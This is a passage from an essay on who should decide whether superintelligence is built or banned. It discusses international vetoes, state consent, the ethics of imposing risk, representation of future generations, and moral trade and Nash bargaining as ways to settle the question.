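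The closest precedent for such control failed over the veto. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would manage all dangerous nuclear activities and no country could veto its own punishment for breaking the rules. The Soviet Union wanted to keep its veto, and it wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs before the new system began rather than after. The two sides never agreed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

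### Small bodies and broad ones

Supporters of a small body argue that a broad one would be slow and lack power over the countries that matter. Scher and colleagues add that delay makes a halt harder to enforce, because AI chips spread to more places and training becomes more efficient. But a small body isn't necessarily decisive. Either of the MIRI council's two members can block a decision, while a majority of the 35 governments on the nuclear agency's board can usually outvote the rest.

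Powerful countries rarely accept majority votes on matters vital to their security. At the San Francisco conference in 1945, when smaller countries objected to the great powers' veto, the American senator Tom Connally tore up a copy of the draft Charter in front of them to show what rejecting the veto would mean. The smaller countries gave way. The veto kept the great powers in the UN, but it also meant the UN could seldom act against them. If a council outvoted the United States or China on superintelligence, that country would probably leave the council.

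Supporters of a broad body reply that the United States and China have only about a fifth of the world's people. A verdict from those two governments would affect everyone else, who had no part in it and might obey only out of fear. The two could also agree to keep the most powerful AI for themselves. Scher and colleagues answer that other countries could join the Council later, and that coalition members would gain security and access to AI infrastructure. But under the consensus rule, each new Council member would add a veto.

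One way to combine the two is to have one body set limits and another act within them. The essay *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could set limits on how officials may respond to an emergency, and later review whether they acted legitimately. The officials could still act quickly. For superintelligence, the UN panel might judge whether scientists agree that it is safe, an assembly might judge whether the public accepts it, and the United States and China might make the final decision.

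Requiring approval from the panel and the assembly as well as the two governments would give more people a say, but it would also make a halt harder to lift. The two governments could promise in advance to lift the halt once the panel and the assembly approved, unless both governments objected. Neither government could then keep the halt in place alone, so one that expected its rival to build superintelligence first would have good reason to refuse to make that promise.

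## Imposing a decision on peoples who reject it

If the United States or China built superintelligence, people in Brazil or Kenya who rejected it would face the same danger as everyone else. If the two countries agreed on a halt instead, people who wanted superintelligence would have to go without it, and somebody would have to stop any country that tried to build it anyway. On most questions countries can make different choices, as when one bans alcohol and its neighbour sells it. But no country can opt out of the effects of a superintelligence, and a ban that exempted one country wouldn't prevent superintelligence. Any verdict would therefore overrule some people, as would having no verdict, though some of them may have better grounds for complaint than others.

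### State consent

International law mostly rests on consent. A treaty creates no obligations for a state that hasn't joined it, and in the *Lotus* case of 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice held that restrictions on a state's independence cannot be presumed. This favours those who want to build superintelligence. The United States has joined no treaty against it, so it can let its companies try without asking Kenya or any other state for consent. A ban would need the agreement of every state it was meant to bind.

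Customary international law can bind a state that has signed no treaty. Under the UN General Assembly's *Identification of customary international law* (2018), a rule becomes customary law if states generally follow it and believe they are legally required to. Silence can count as acceptance if a state was in a position to react, so a treaty against superintelligence could gradually come to bind countries that had ignored it. But most countries can't build superintelligence, so the fact that they aren't building it is little evidence of what they think the law requires.

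A state can also escape a customary rule by objecting clearly while the rule is forming and continuing to object. The United States, Britain and France did this in 2017, when other countries adopted the treaty banning nuclear weapons. They declared that they would never join the treaty and would not accept that it contributed to customary law. The countries most able to build superintelligence could object in the same way, and the rule would then bind everyone except them.

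A few norms, called peremptory norms, bind even persistent objectors. The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification and legal consequences of peremptory norms* (2022) lists eight, including the prohibitions of aggression, genocide and slavery and the right of self-determination. A norm can become peremptory if a very large and representative majority of states accepts that no exceptions are allowed. If most of the world came to think of building superintelligence as it thinks of slavery, an American objection would have no legal force. However, only a later norm of the same rank can modify a peremptory norm, so the one legal way to bind objectors would also produce the ban that is hardest to lift.

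Some lawyers think states already have relevant duties. The Institut de Droit International (2023), an association of international lawyers, quotes a ruling that states must ensure activities under their control respect the environment of other states. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states must regulate AI even though nobody knows how likely it is to cause extinction. They base this duty on the right to life and the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty is no excuse for putting off measures against serious and irreversible harm.

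If they are right, Kenya already has a legal complaint against any country that lets its companies race ahead. But Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still dispute exactly what the precautionary principle requires, and a duty to regulate a danger doesn't oblige a government to ban it. A government that licensed its AI companies and tested their models could say it had complied.

Sayapin (2026), in *International Law for a Fragile World*, argues that some technologies need collective constraint whether or not each state consents. One of his examples is the gene drive, which spreads a genetic trait through a wild population. A single government could authorise a release that permanently changes ecosystems across a region. The same reasoning applies to superintelligence, but Sayapin doesn't identify a body that could impose the constraint.

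Weakening the requirement of consent might not help countries like Kenya. *The Decay of Consent* (Krisch, 2014) examined antitrust, climate change and terrorist financing, and found that much of international law still relied on consent, but that governments increasingly worked around it through informal and unilateral measures, often with some states ranked well above others. A poor country can refuse to sign a treaty, but it has much less protection against a rule that powerful countries enforce without one.

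### Who is entitled to a say

Democratic theorists usually start with people rather than states. Under the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to a maxim in Justinian's law code that what touches all must be approved by all. The political scientist Robert Dahl thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion, but worried about where it led. A friend from Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in U.S. elections.

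Robert Goodin accepted that kind of conclusion in 2007, in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*. Who is affected by a decision depends on what the voters choose, which in turn depends on who votes. To avoid this circularity, Goodin would give a vote to everyone who might be affected by any possible outcome. For most decisions this seems extravagant, since it would let Peruvians vote on Norwegian taxes. It is much more plausible for superintelligence, because all four options could greatly affect everyone alive.

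The principle counts equally against building superintelligence and banning it if a few governments decide alone. An American company that builds it without asking Kenyans excludes them, and so does a ban written only by the American and Chinese governments. What the principle requires also depends on whether people are owed a say or a veto. Dahl's version gives people only a right to take part, so a nation that loses a fair worldwide vote has received what it was owed. The Roman maxim requires everyone's approval, which would bring back the problems of a unanimity rule.

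Under the rival all-subjected principle, the people who must obey a decision should have a say in it. A ban on building superintelligence binds everyone, so everyone should have a say in it. But a company that builds superintelligence gives Kenyans no orders, so they would have no claim to a say even though the superintelligence might kill them, which is hard to accept. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, conclude that even the best version of the principle has serious difficulties, and suggest treating it as part of the all-affected principle. A superintelligence might also come to govern people, subjecting them to an authority they had no part in creating.

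Including everyone in the vote might still not justify imposing the decision. Goodin (2011) argues in *Democratically Binding* that an ideal democracy could extend the vote without limit but would still need limits on what people may vote on. One plausible limit would rule out decisions that prevent people from ever governing themselves again. It would rule out building a superintelligence that nobody could control, and it might rule out a permanent ban if the people enforcing it could no longer be removed from power.

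### When it is acceptable to expose others to risk

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from the idea that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others. Taken literally, this would forbid driving, since every driver endangers pedestrians. Hansson therefore allows the right to be overridden when the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. Drivers endanger each other, but most people gain from living in a society with cars.

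This differs from adding up everyone's risks and benefits. Suppose a project would give two people a gain of 100 each and give eight others nothing, while exposing all ten to a 5% chance of losing 200. The expected loss is 10 per person, or 100 in total, against a total gain of 200. The project would pass a cost-benefit analysis. Hansson would not approve it, because eight people would each bear an expected loss so that two could gain.

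Building superintelligence today looks much like this project. The danger would be worldwide, while a few companies and governments would control the gains. The builders could improve their case by lowering the risk and guaranteeing everyone a share. If they did enough, Hansson's account might permit them to proceed even if some nations objected, because it requires that people benefit, not that they agree. But someone has to judge what counts as a benefit, and a nation that values governing itself more than wealth might not accept the builders' answer.

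A ban also leaves people at risk, because they may die of something a superintelligence could have cured. It prevents others from trying to save these people, though its supporters could describe it as merely failing to save them. It resembles a law that stops a dying patient from taking an untested drug, except that the drug endangers only the patient and superintelligence would endanger everyone. A ban that applied equally to all countries would also be closer to a fair system, since everyone would give up the same option and receive the same protection.

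A people could reasonably refuse superintelligence even after scientists had declared it safe. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) imagines checking a revolver and concluding that it is empty. If somebody then asked to point it at his head and pull the trigger, he could sensibly say no, because he would need more certainty with his life at stake. He adds that for people who aren't experts, the chance that the experts are wrong may be a large part of the risk. This is a good defence of reluctant nations against the charge of irrationality, but it doesn't show that they may hold everyone else back indefinitely, because no amount of checking would make the revolver perfectly safe.

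### Whether good results are enough

On instrumental views, people's rejection of a decision doesn't matter for its own sake. The philosopher Richard Arneson, for example, values democracy as a tool for producing good results and denies that anyone has a basic right to a share of power. If a ban on superintelligence prevented extinction, an instrumentalist could consider the ban legitimate even if most of the world had opposed it. An instrumentalist could also consider it legitimate for a company to build superintelligence against public opinion if doing so cured most diseases.

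People disagree about what the results would be, which is a problem for instrumentalism. On the same instrumentalist theory, an engineer who expects superintelligence to save millions of lives a year would feel entitled to break the ban, and a general who expects it to kill everyone would feel entitled to bomb the engineer's laboratory. A more careful instrumentalist would ask which procedures tend to get such questions right, and would probably want independent scientists, open debate and some check on people with money at stake. That again favours a broad process, but it gives a nation no separate ground to complain about being overruled.

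### Whether a ban is easier to undo

Supporters of a ban often argue that a ban, unlike building superintelligence, can be reversed. On this argument, people who object to building have a stronger complaint when overruled than people who object to a ban, because they also stand to lose the ability to correct the decision.

Bostrom replies that people die during a delay, but how much this matters to someone depends heavily on their age. Suppose again that a superintelligence would prevent all deaths if it went well, and that waiting ten years would eliminate a 5% risk of its killing everyone. A 30-year-old with a 0.1% chance of dying each year has about a 1% chance of dying during the wait, while an 80-year-old with a 6% chance each year has about a 46% chance. If both think only of themselves, the 30-year-old should want to wait and the 80-year-old should want to build now.

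The asymmetry is therefore between peoples, not individuals. A nation survives a ten-year delay even though many of its members don't, and the survivors can change their minds, which nobody can do after extinction. So people who object to building have the stronger complaint on behalf of their country, but this is a poor answer to an 80-year-old who asks why they should die because of the ban.

Another reply is that a formally reversible ban may not be reversible in practice. Enforcing one would mean tracking chips, monitoring laboratories and interviewing researchers, and governments that did this might not want to stop. Scher and colleagues concede that their draft treaty creates some openings for authoritarian abuse, but argue that the present race is worse because between one and ten people might end up controlling the first superintelligence. That is a strong reason to prefer a ban to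 a race, but it doesn't show that the enforcers would give up their powers once the danger had passed.

Unequal arrangements can outlast their original terms. The 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons let five countries keep their weapons while the other members promised not to acquire any. It was due to run for 25 years, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. If either the United States or China could keep a halt on superintelligence in force alone, Kenya could no more undo the halt than it could undo a launch. How much easier a halt is to reverse than a launch depends on the rule for ending the halt and on who can use it.

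### Poorer countries

Most poor countries have no company that could build superintelligence, so they would bear the risk of failure without having taken part in the decision. They might not share in the gains from success either. The owners could charge what they liked for new medicines and machines, and if a superintelligence did most of the world's work cheaply, countries that now compete on low wages could lose their main advantage. On Hansson's account, poor countries have a strong complaint, though a binding promise to share the gains might partly meet it.

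People in poorer countries could also have a strong complaint against a ban. People in Nigeria, Vietnam and India are among the most hopeful about AI, and countries that are already rich can wait more easily. Poor countries have faced a similar request before, when governments that had industrialised with coal asked them to burn less of it. A government could accept that superintelligence is dangerous and still object to a ban on these grounds, asking why the countries that created the danger should write the rules.

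How much a ban would slow their growth depends on what it covers. About one in ten children born in Nigeria dies before age five, mostly from illnesses that doctors can already prevent or treat. These children need clinics and clean water more than a superintelligence, and existing AI could help run the clinics. Scher and colleagues would allow continued work on AI for medical diagnosis, drug discovery and other specific uses. However, their draft would forbid research into more efficient AI chips, which might keep AI expensive where people can least afford it. It would let anyone keep up to 16 advanced chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. A university in Lagos that wanted more would have to accept foreign monitoring.

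A poor country could reasonably object both to building superintelligence and to banning it, because others would make either decision. Giving the country a real part in writing the ban would answer that objection, whereas exemptions for useful AI would not. But its government might still not represent its people. A president who refused to join the ban might want a data centre for surveillance rather than economic growth, and citizens who feared superintelligence would then need protection from their own government's choice.

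### Coercing a state that refuses

In Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, which Fung and Gray discuss, a billionaire in Texas starts cooling the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere, which helps some regions and harms others. The countries it harms have no say in the project, so they send spies, and one sends soldiers for what it calls climate peacekeeping. Leaving people out of a decision doesn't make them accept it, and some of them will be able to oppose it with military force.

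A state could impose a decision about AI on peoples who reject it even without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how a state might stop a rival's project by spying on it, secretly damaging its training runs, attacking its power supply or, as a last resort, bombing its data centres, though it presents bombing as probably unnecessary. An essay in *Persuasion* urges the United States to adopt an official policy of preventing superintelligence anywhere in the world while also seeking an international agreement.

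The draft by Scher and colleagues, which allows force as a last resort, tries to limit such attacks. Force would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the attackers would have to state publicly what would make them stop. They could not annex territory or change a government. These limits are sensible, but the Executive Council would judge whether a member had respected them. Since the Council decides by consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

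The draft relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter. The Charter describes this as a right to respond to an armed attack, and training an AI model isn't an armed attack in the ordinary sense. Many lawyers would also allow force against an imminent attack, but far fewer against a danger that may be years away. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. The Council could authorise force itself, but not against a country that holds a veto or has an ally that does.

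If the clause on force amounted to permission for aggression, the whole treaty would be void, including the halt. Under the International Law Commission's conclusions, a treaty is entirely void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm when states conclude it, and the prohibition of aggression is such a norm. A court would probably read the clause narrowly to avoid this result, but the drafters could avoid the risk by leaving decisions about force to the Security Council.

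Illegal acts can still be morally right. If a man were building a bomb in his basement that might destroy the whole street, his neighbours could rightly stop him even if he had never agreed to the rules. A state building superintelligence would similarly be putting everyone else's lives at risk. But the neighbours would normally call the police. Countries have no police, so a state that felt threatened would have to judge its own case, perhaps against a competitor.

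Expected deaths alone are a bad guide to when force is justified. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of producing superintelligence, which would then have a 10% chance of killing everyone. With 8.3 billion people alive, that is 83 million expected deaths, which seems to justify almost any attack. But even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means 8,300 expected deaths, so the same reasoning would permit bombing laboratories on a rumour. An attack could also cause more expected deaths than the project. If attacking a nuclear-armed country had a 2% chance of starting a war that killed five billion people, the expected toll would be 100 million. A defensible rule would need a minimum standard of evidence as well as a calculation of expected deaths.

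The case for coercion is much stronger if the refusing state had a fair chance to help write the ban, the enforcers obey it too, and there is a workable way to end the ban. It is weak if the enforcers continue their own projects. It also depends on whether the state is building superintelligence or only refusing to sign. Scher and colleagues suggest that economic sanctions could be used in both cases, to stop countries that are building it and to persuade reluctant ones to join the agreement. But a country that won't sign and has no large data centres endangers nobody, and sanctions would punish its people for their government's disagreement. Other countries may have a right to check that it isn't building anything dangerous, but not to force it to sign.

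## Speaking for future generations

People born after a decision about superintelligence can't vote on it or object beforehand, although they may be most of the people it affects. John and MacAskill point out in *Longtermist Institutional Reform* that humanity would have hundreds of thousands of years left even if it lasted only as long as a typical species. At the current rate of about 130 million births a year, 65 trillion people would be born over the next 500,000 years, nearly 8,000 for everyone alive today.

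If everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, future generations have a strong claim to one. But if they had votes in proportion to their numbers, whoever cast those votes would decide everything. Most proposals therefore give them a proxy with limited powers, though somebody still has to work out what the proxy should ask for.

### Who the future people would be

If a couple conceives a month later than they otherwise would have, they have a different child. Large policies affect where people live, whom they meet and when they have children, so after a few generations they change who exists. *The Nonidentity Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes Derek Parfit's case Depletion, in which a community uses up its resources instead of conserving them. People are slightly better off for two centuries, and then life gets much worse. But the people living then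 would never have existed if the community had conserved its resources. If their lives are still worth living, the choice wasn't bad for them. Most people think it was wrong anyway, which conflicts with the common intuition that a bad act must be bad for somebody.

A decision on superintelligence would change who is born in the same way. If the world banned it in 2027, a woman born in 2130 might die at 50 of a cancer that a superintelligence could have cured. She couldn't complain that the ban left her worse off, because without it she would almost certainly never have been born. People born into a world run by a superintelligence couldn't complain that building it left them worse off either, unless their lives were not worth living. So there is no single group of future people whose wishes a proxy could try to guess, because each option would produce a different group, most of whom would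 exist only because that option was chosen.

A proxy could instead ask which future contains better lives, whoever lives them. That gives the intuitive answer in Depletion, but some theories of this kind lead to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a vast population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives. A proxy would also need a view on extinction, which would leave no future people.

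### How different proxies would vote

Philosophers disagree about whether preventing happy lives is a loss. Totalists think it is, while person-affecting views, as *Population Ethics* defines them, deny that we have reason to add happy lives to the world for their own sake. Suppose four proxies agree that building superintelligence today carries a 10% risk of extinction, and that the risk will fall to 1% over the next fifty years and then stay there.

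| Proxy's view | Is extinction a loss of future lives that matters? | Likely vote |
|---|---|---|
| Totalist | yes, an enormous one | conditional |
| Critical-level | only if those lives would be good enough | conditional, or never if they would be mediocre |
| Person-affecting | no | none on behalf of the unborn, unless they might be miserable |
| Antinatalist | no, it would be an improvement | build now or never, depending on what follows |

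The totalist is extremely patient, because waiting a year uses up at most about one 500,000th of humanity's future. A year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than 0.0002 percentage points. For people who care only about the present population, the threshold calculated earlier was about 0.8 percentage points, 4,000 times as high. In this example, a fixed delay of fifty years would suit the totalist just as well as waiting until a condition is met, but only because everyone knows when the risk will stop falling. The totalist would strongly oppose a permanent ban if superintelligence could greatly improve or extend the future. If it would allow humanity to last ten times as long, a totalist choosing only between building now and never building would accept a risk of up to 90%.

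In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer defends a person-affecting view. He accepts that there is moral pressure to avoid extinction but denies that the happiness of possible people contributes to it. A proxy who agreed with him might still vote against building superintelligence now, but for other reasons, such as the deaths of people already alive.

*Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (Roberts, 2025) describes antinatalists as thinking it would be better for humanity to go extinct than to survive for a very long time, even if the additional people would have been happy. An antinatalist might see the danger of superintelligence as a point in its favour, or might vote never to build it for fear that it would create trillions of digital minds. Few governments would appoint an antinatalist to speak for future generations, but by refusing, they would take a side on whether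 future lives are worth having before the proxy had spoken.

### The interests of people alive now

Bostrom's paper on timing, which leaves out people who may never exist, shows how different the interests of the living could be. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it goes well, everyone's risk of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years. Building at once rather than never raises life expectancy if

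(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

where p is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone. This holds as long as p is below about 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

These limits apply only to a choice between launching now and never launching. When people can also wait, Bostrom finds that an early launch is favoured if safety progress is either very fast or very slow, because waiting soon becomes unnecessary in the first case and is nearly useless in the second. The best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and progress is slow. His advice to pause briefly before deployment comes from a more detailed model, in which safety research speeds up once there is a finished system to study. That pause often lasts months or a few years.

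Bostrom argues that people who are sick or poor, like the old, have less to lose and should, if they think only of themselves, want superintelligence sooner. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore usually make the best date for building it earlier. But people also disagree about the risk. Haggstrom, who is 58, fears that the race to build superintelligence could kill him before he reaches 65.

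Better medicine could bring living people closer to the totalist's view on how long to wait for superintelligence. Bostrom considers a case in which people become confident that ageing will slow by 90% within five years. Waiting fifty years for a safer superintelligence would then carry less risk of death for them than waiting ten years does now. If a tool-only period produced such a treatment, people would find it much easier to accept extending the period.

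Bostrom doesn't claim that the interests of existing people settle the matter. He notes that his earlier work showed that very long delays can be best from an impersonal point of view if they reduce existential risk. In reply to critics, he suggested that concern for existing people might be one caucus in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which different moral views have delegates. Real parliaments have tried to give future people representation.

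### Commissioners and an unfunded envoy

Israel and Hungary each gave an office for future generations considerable power and soon took it back. In 2001 Israel's parliament created a Commissioner for Future Generations, who could demand information from government agencies, take part in committee debates and initiate bills, according to Ekeli's *Constitutional Experiments* (2009). Hungary appointed an ombudsman in 2008. *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations* (Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) reports that both offices could delay decisions and take legal action, and that both came to be seen as too intrusive. Israel abolished its commissioner after about five years. Since 2012 Hungary has had only a deputy commissioner within its national human rights institution.

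Wales still has its commissioner, whose office was created by a 2015 law and has weaker powers. The commissioner can review a public body's conduct and make recommendations, and the body must publish a response explaining why it rejects any of them. The first commissioner used this power twice. Her best-known success was her campaign against a £1.4 billion motorway around Newport, which the government cancelled in 2019. The first minister said the 2015 law had been instrumental in the decision, although someone closely involved with the office told Averchenkova and colleagues that the commissioner "doesn't have the power to stop things from happening".

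An international guardian would probably be weaker still. In September 2024 world leaders adopted the UN Declaration on Future Generations, the first intergovernmental agreement to formally recognise the interests of people not yet born. They took note of a plan to appoint a Special Envoy to promote those interests, but in June 2025 the UN's budget committee declined to fund the post (Tilbury 2026, *Future Generations in Global Governance*). The UN's progress tracker lists the appointment as "temporarily on hold" because of the organisation's finances and reforms (United Nations, *Paragraph 32(a)*).

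Other, more routine work has continued. The UN has planned a network of officials to encourage long-term thinking across its agencies, and the General Assembly will review the Declaration in 2028. The European Commission adopted its own strategy on fairness between generations in March 2026. Tilbury argues that such work may prove as important as the envoy. But the envoy would only have been an advocate, and governments that won't fund that role are unlikely to let a representative of future generations veto superintelligence.

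### Reserved seats and a second chamber

Other proposals put the proxies inside the legislature. The political theorist Andrew Dobson suggested reserving some seats for representatives of the future and letting environmental organisations elect them. The philosopher Kristian Skagen Ekeli objected that this plan gave environmentalists two votes each and assumed they knew best what future people need. He proposed reserving perhaps 5% of seats and giving every voter a second vote to fill them. In a decision about superintelligence, Ekeli's version would at least let totalists and their opponents compete for the seats, but voters might use both votes to protect themselves.

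John and MacAskill suggest a stronger but more speculative reform for the long term, an upper house devoted to future generations. No law could pass without its consent. A lottery would choose its members, some from among experts, and their pensions would depend on how well their decisions turned out decades later. In one version, members of a future upper house would set those pensions, knowing that their own successors would judge them.

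Pensions of this kind might work well for public debt or the climate, but they work less well for extinction, because nobody would be left to cut the pension of a member who had voted to build. If a member kept a permanent ban in place, the people judging that member would have grown up under the ban and might never know what they had missed.

### A minority's right to delay

Ekeli's later proposal doesn't require special representatives. If at least a third of legislators believed a bill might seriously harm future people, they could delay it until after the next election or send it to a referendum one to two years later. They would first have to present a plausible case for expecting harm. Opponents of the delay, perhaps a tenth of the legislature, could challenge it in court, where they would have to rebut that case. After the delay, a simple majority of legislators or voters would decide.

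Under this rule, a minority could only postpone a decision, whereas a two-thirds requirement would let it block one. There are no world elections to wait for, so a treaty on superintelligence would need to set a fixed delay, such as two years. The treaty would also have to specify whether a minority could delay an amended proposal again. If it could, a third of the members might keep a ban in force forever by repeating the same objection.

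Ekeli recognises that legislators might use the rule to obstruct bills they disliked for other reasons. He hopes that having to make their case in public and risking their seats would deter them. Governments in a world assembly would have less to fear from voters, and they could easily make a plausible case for harm by citing surveys of AI researchers.

Legislators may also disagree about what is good for future people. A majority might support nuclear power to protect them from climate change while a minority fears the waste. Ekeli replies that his rule leaves such disputes open and only gives people more time to consider them. That is a good reply when nothing irreversible happens in the meantime. But if a minority used the rule to delay a ban on superintelligence, companies could keep trying to build it. A treaty would do better to let a minority delay only decisions to permit building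 it, even though totalists could fairly say that a permanent ban might harm the future too.

### Playing the part of future people

The Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo wanted future people to be represented in the discussion. In his approach, Future Design, some participants act as an "imaginary future generation" and negotiate on its behalf. *Designing the world with future generations in mind* (2022), an article on the Intergenerational Foundation's site, traces the idea to a dinner at the University of Massachusetts about ten years earlier, and to the Iroquois practice of making important decisions as if they were living seven generations in the future.

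Saijo and colleagues tested this in 2014 with students at Kochi University of Technology and published the results in 2017. They analysed the choices of 180 students in 12 chains, each made up of five "generations" of three students. The first generation in a chain could share 3,600 yen or 2,700 yen. If it took the larger sum, both amounts fell by 900 yen for the next generation, which then faced the same kind of choice. If it took the smaller sum, the amounts stayed the same. In seven of the chains, one student in each generation had to speak for the generations that followed, but was still paid from the present generation's share.

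Groups with a representative of the future chose the sustainable option in 21 of 35 cases (60%), compared with 7 of 25 (28%) for groups without one. The representatives also influenced the other members, 54% of whom ended up favouring the sustainable option, compared with 28% of students in groups without a representative. However, about three in ten representatives ended up favouring the larger payment for their own group. Having a representative made a difference mainly in groups where at least one member was not already inclined to be generous. When all three members were, about half the groups chose the sustainable option with or without a representative.

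The experiment was small, and each group could see what earlier groups in its chain had chosen, so the 60 decisions were not fully independent. The researchers also warned that Japanese students might have felt pressure to do what their professors seemed to want, and that participants could see later groups in the waiting room. *Reconciling intergenerational conflicts with imaginary future generations* (Hara, Yoshioka and colleagues, 2017) describes a trial of the method in a Japanese municipality, where groups speaking for future residents negotiated with groups speaking for present ones. This was closer to real politics, but a town's plans have no payoffs that researchers can add up to see whether future residents gained.

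Future generations may not need proxies if people already care about the future and everyone has to obey the result. In a 2014 experiment, Oliver Hauser and colleagues let groups vote on how much to take from a resource that later groups would inherit. When every member had to take the median amount voted for, groups were far less likely to exhaust the resource. Voting protected the resource less when it didn't bind everyone. A ban on superintelligence would also fail to bind everyone if a country with advanced AI companies stayed outside it.

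### Information or another veto

The students in Kochi knew that later groups wanted more yen, and those groups were going to exist whatever anyone chose. A proxy in a debate on superintelligence would have neither advantage. Role-playing might make people take the future more seriously, but it couldn't settle whether it is a loss if a trillion happy lives never happen.

Proxies can still add information that living people would otherwise neglect. John and MacAskill propose "posterity impact statements", which would assess a law's long-term effects without discounting harm because it is centuries away. A statement on superintelligence could compare how each option affects the chance of extinction, the number of people who might live and how well they might live. It could then show how the ranking of options changes under different views of population ethics. Governments would learn more from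 this comparison than from an official who claimed to know what future people want.

A proxy with a veto would have to choose among those views and, like any additional veto player, would make agreement harder. A totalist proxy could block both building now and a permanent ban, which would leave only waiting. It would support waiting another year for even a tiny fall in risk, and its reasons would be almost as strong a century later, when there would still be trillions of people to come. In principle it would agree to build once waiting no longer helped, but it would be hard to show that the risk would never fall by another 0.0002 percentage points.

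Averchenkova and colleagues favour an arrangement from climate policy, in which governments must consider a guardian's advice at critical stages and publicly explain any decision to reject it. For superintelligence, governments could appoint several proxies with openly different views of population ethics and give them, at most, the power to demand a single delay. Future people still could not choose or dismiss their representatives, but no single proxy could hold up a verdict indefinitely in their name.

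## Bargains and compensation in place of a single verdict

When a government picks one option after hearing from voters, scientists and proxies for the unborn, everyone who wanted a different one loses. In a bargain, the parties keep their values and settle on terms that each prefers to no deal. People who want superintelligence might pay those who don't to accept it under strict conditions, or agree to a long delay in return for something else they want.

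### Moral trade

Most trade happens because people have different tastes or resources, but *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) draws attention to trade that happens because they have different moral views. In its main example, Victoria cares most about animal suffering and Paul about global poverty. Paul becomes a vegetarian, which he finds slightly inconvenient, and in return Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Both think the deal makes the world better, although neither has persuaded the other.

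People with opposite views can trade too. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. Since the two gifts would roughly cancel out, both prefer to send the money to Oxfam instead. Companies that lobby for faster AI and campaigners who lobby against it could in principle agree to spend their lobbying money on safety research.

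A more important trade is possible between totalists, who lose almost nothing by waiting, and people who care mainly about those alive today. Totalists could offer to fund a huge programme of medical research using narrow AI in return for support for a longer delay. In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill list different attitudes to time among the reasons for moral trade, and add that people with similar values may have less to trade. For example, two believers who each want everyone to worship a different god can offer each other little, but either could easily make a deal with an environmentalist.

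Each party compares a deal with what would happen otherwise, and refuses if the deal is worse by its own standards. Ord imagines two people who plan to spend Sunday on separate good causes. They would achieve more by working together, but each thinks that joining the other's project would be slightly worse than working alone. They could toss a coin, but in Ord's example it is better for both if one joins the other's project in return for a donation to a favourite charity. Few people would want to toss a coin between building superintelligence and never building it, so side payments matter even more there.

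### Actual and hypothetical compensation

Economists often approve of a change if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, even if they never pay them. Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed versions of this test in 1939. Kaldor approved of a change if the winners could make up the losers' losses and still come out ahead. Hicks approved of a change if the losers couldn't afford to pay the winners to give it up.

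Suppose that, compared with a ban, building superintelligence under strict conditions is worth 100 to the people who want it and costs the people who object 30. The numbers in this example are illustrative. Conditional building passes both tests, because the builders could pay the objectors 30 and keep 70, while the objectors would not pay the 100 needed to keep the ban. But an unregulated race worth 80 to the builders and costing the objectors 50 would also pass, even if the objectors received nothing.

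The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that the compensation test is unconvincing if the winners don't compensate the losers and unnecessary if they do, since everyone is then better off. The test also favours the rich when economists measure gains and losses in money, because a poor family in Malawi could afford only a little to avoid a risk, however much they feared it. A bargain avoids both problems only if the compensation is actually paid and the objectors are free to refuse it.

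### The Nash solution and the default

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem*, worked out which deal two rational parties should reach. His answer depends on the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they make no deal. He wanted a rule that met four conditions:

- Neither party could do better without the other doing worse.
- Parties in identical positions get identical results.
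- The deal doesn't depend on the units in which each party's welfare is measured.
- Ruling out deals that the parties would not have chosen anyway makes no difference.

Only one rule meets all four. It picks the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point.

Let x be the amount that builders transfer to objectors in return for accepting conditional building. The builders then end up with 100 − x and the objectors with x − 30. If no deal means a ban, both get 0 without one, so the rule maximises

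(100 − x)(x − 30),

which gives x = 65. If no deal means an unregulated race, the builders get 80 without a deal and the objectors get −50. The builders' gain from a deal is then (100 − x) − 80, or 20 − x, and the objectors' gain is (x − 30) + 50, or x + 20. The rule maximises

(20 − x)(x + 20),

which gives x = 0.

| If there is no deal | Transfer to objectors | Builders end up with | Objectors end up with |
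|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 65 | 35 | 35 |
| Unregulated race | 0 | 100 | −30 |

Whether the default is a ban or a race, the resulting policy is conditional building, but the default largely determines who gets paid. If it is a ban, objectors receive more in compensation than they lose. If it is a race, they accept an uncompensated loss of 30 because they would lose 50 in the race. They also couldn't buy a ban, since they would pay at most 50 and the builders would want at least 80.

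If nobody knows which default would follow, the transfer lies in between. When both sides think a ban would follow with probability q, and care only about average outcomes, the formula gives x = 65q. The objectors recover their full loss of 30 only if q is at least 46%, so each side has a strong reason to fight over the default before bargaining over anything else. Companies are currently free to try to build superintelligence, so objectors would be negotiating from a default closer to the race than to a ban.

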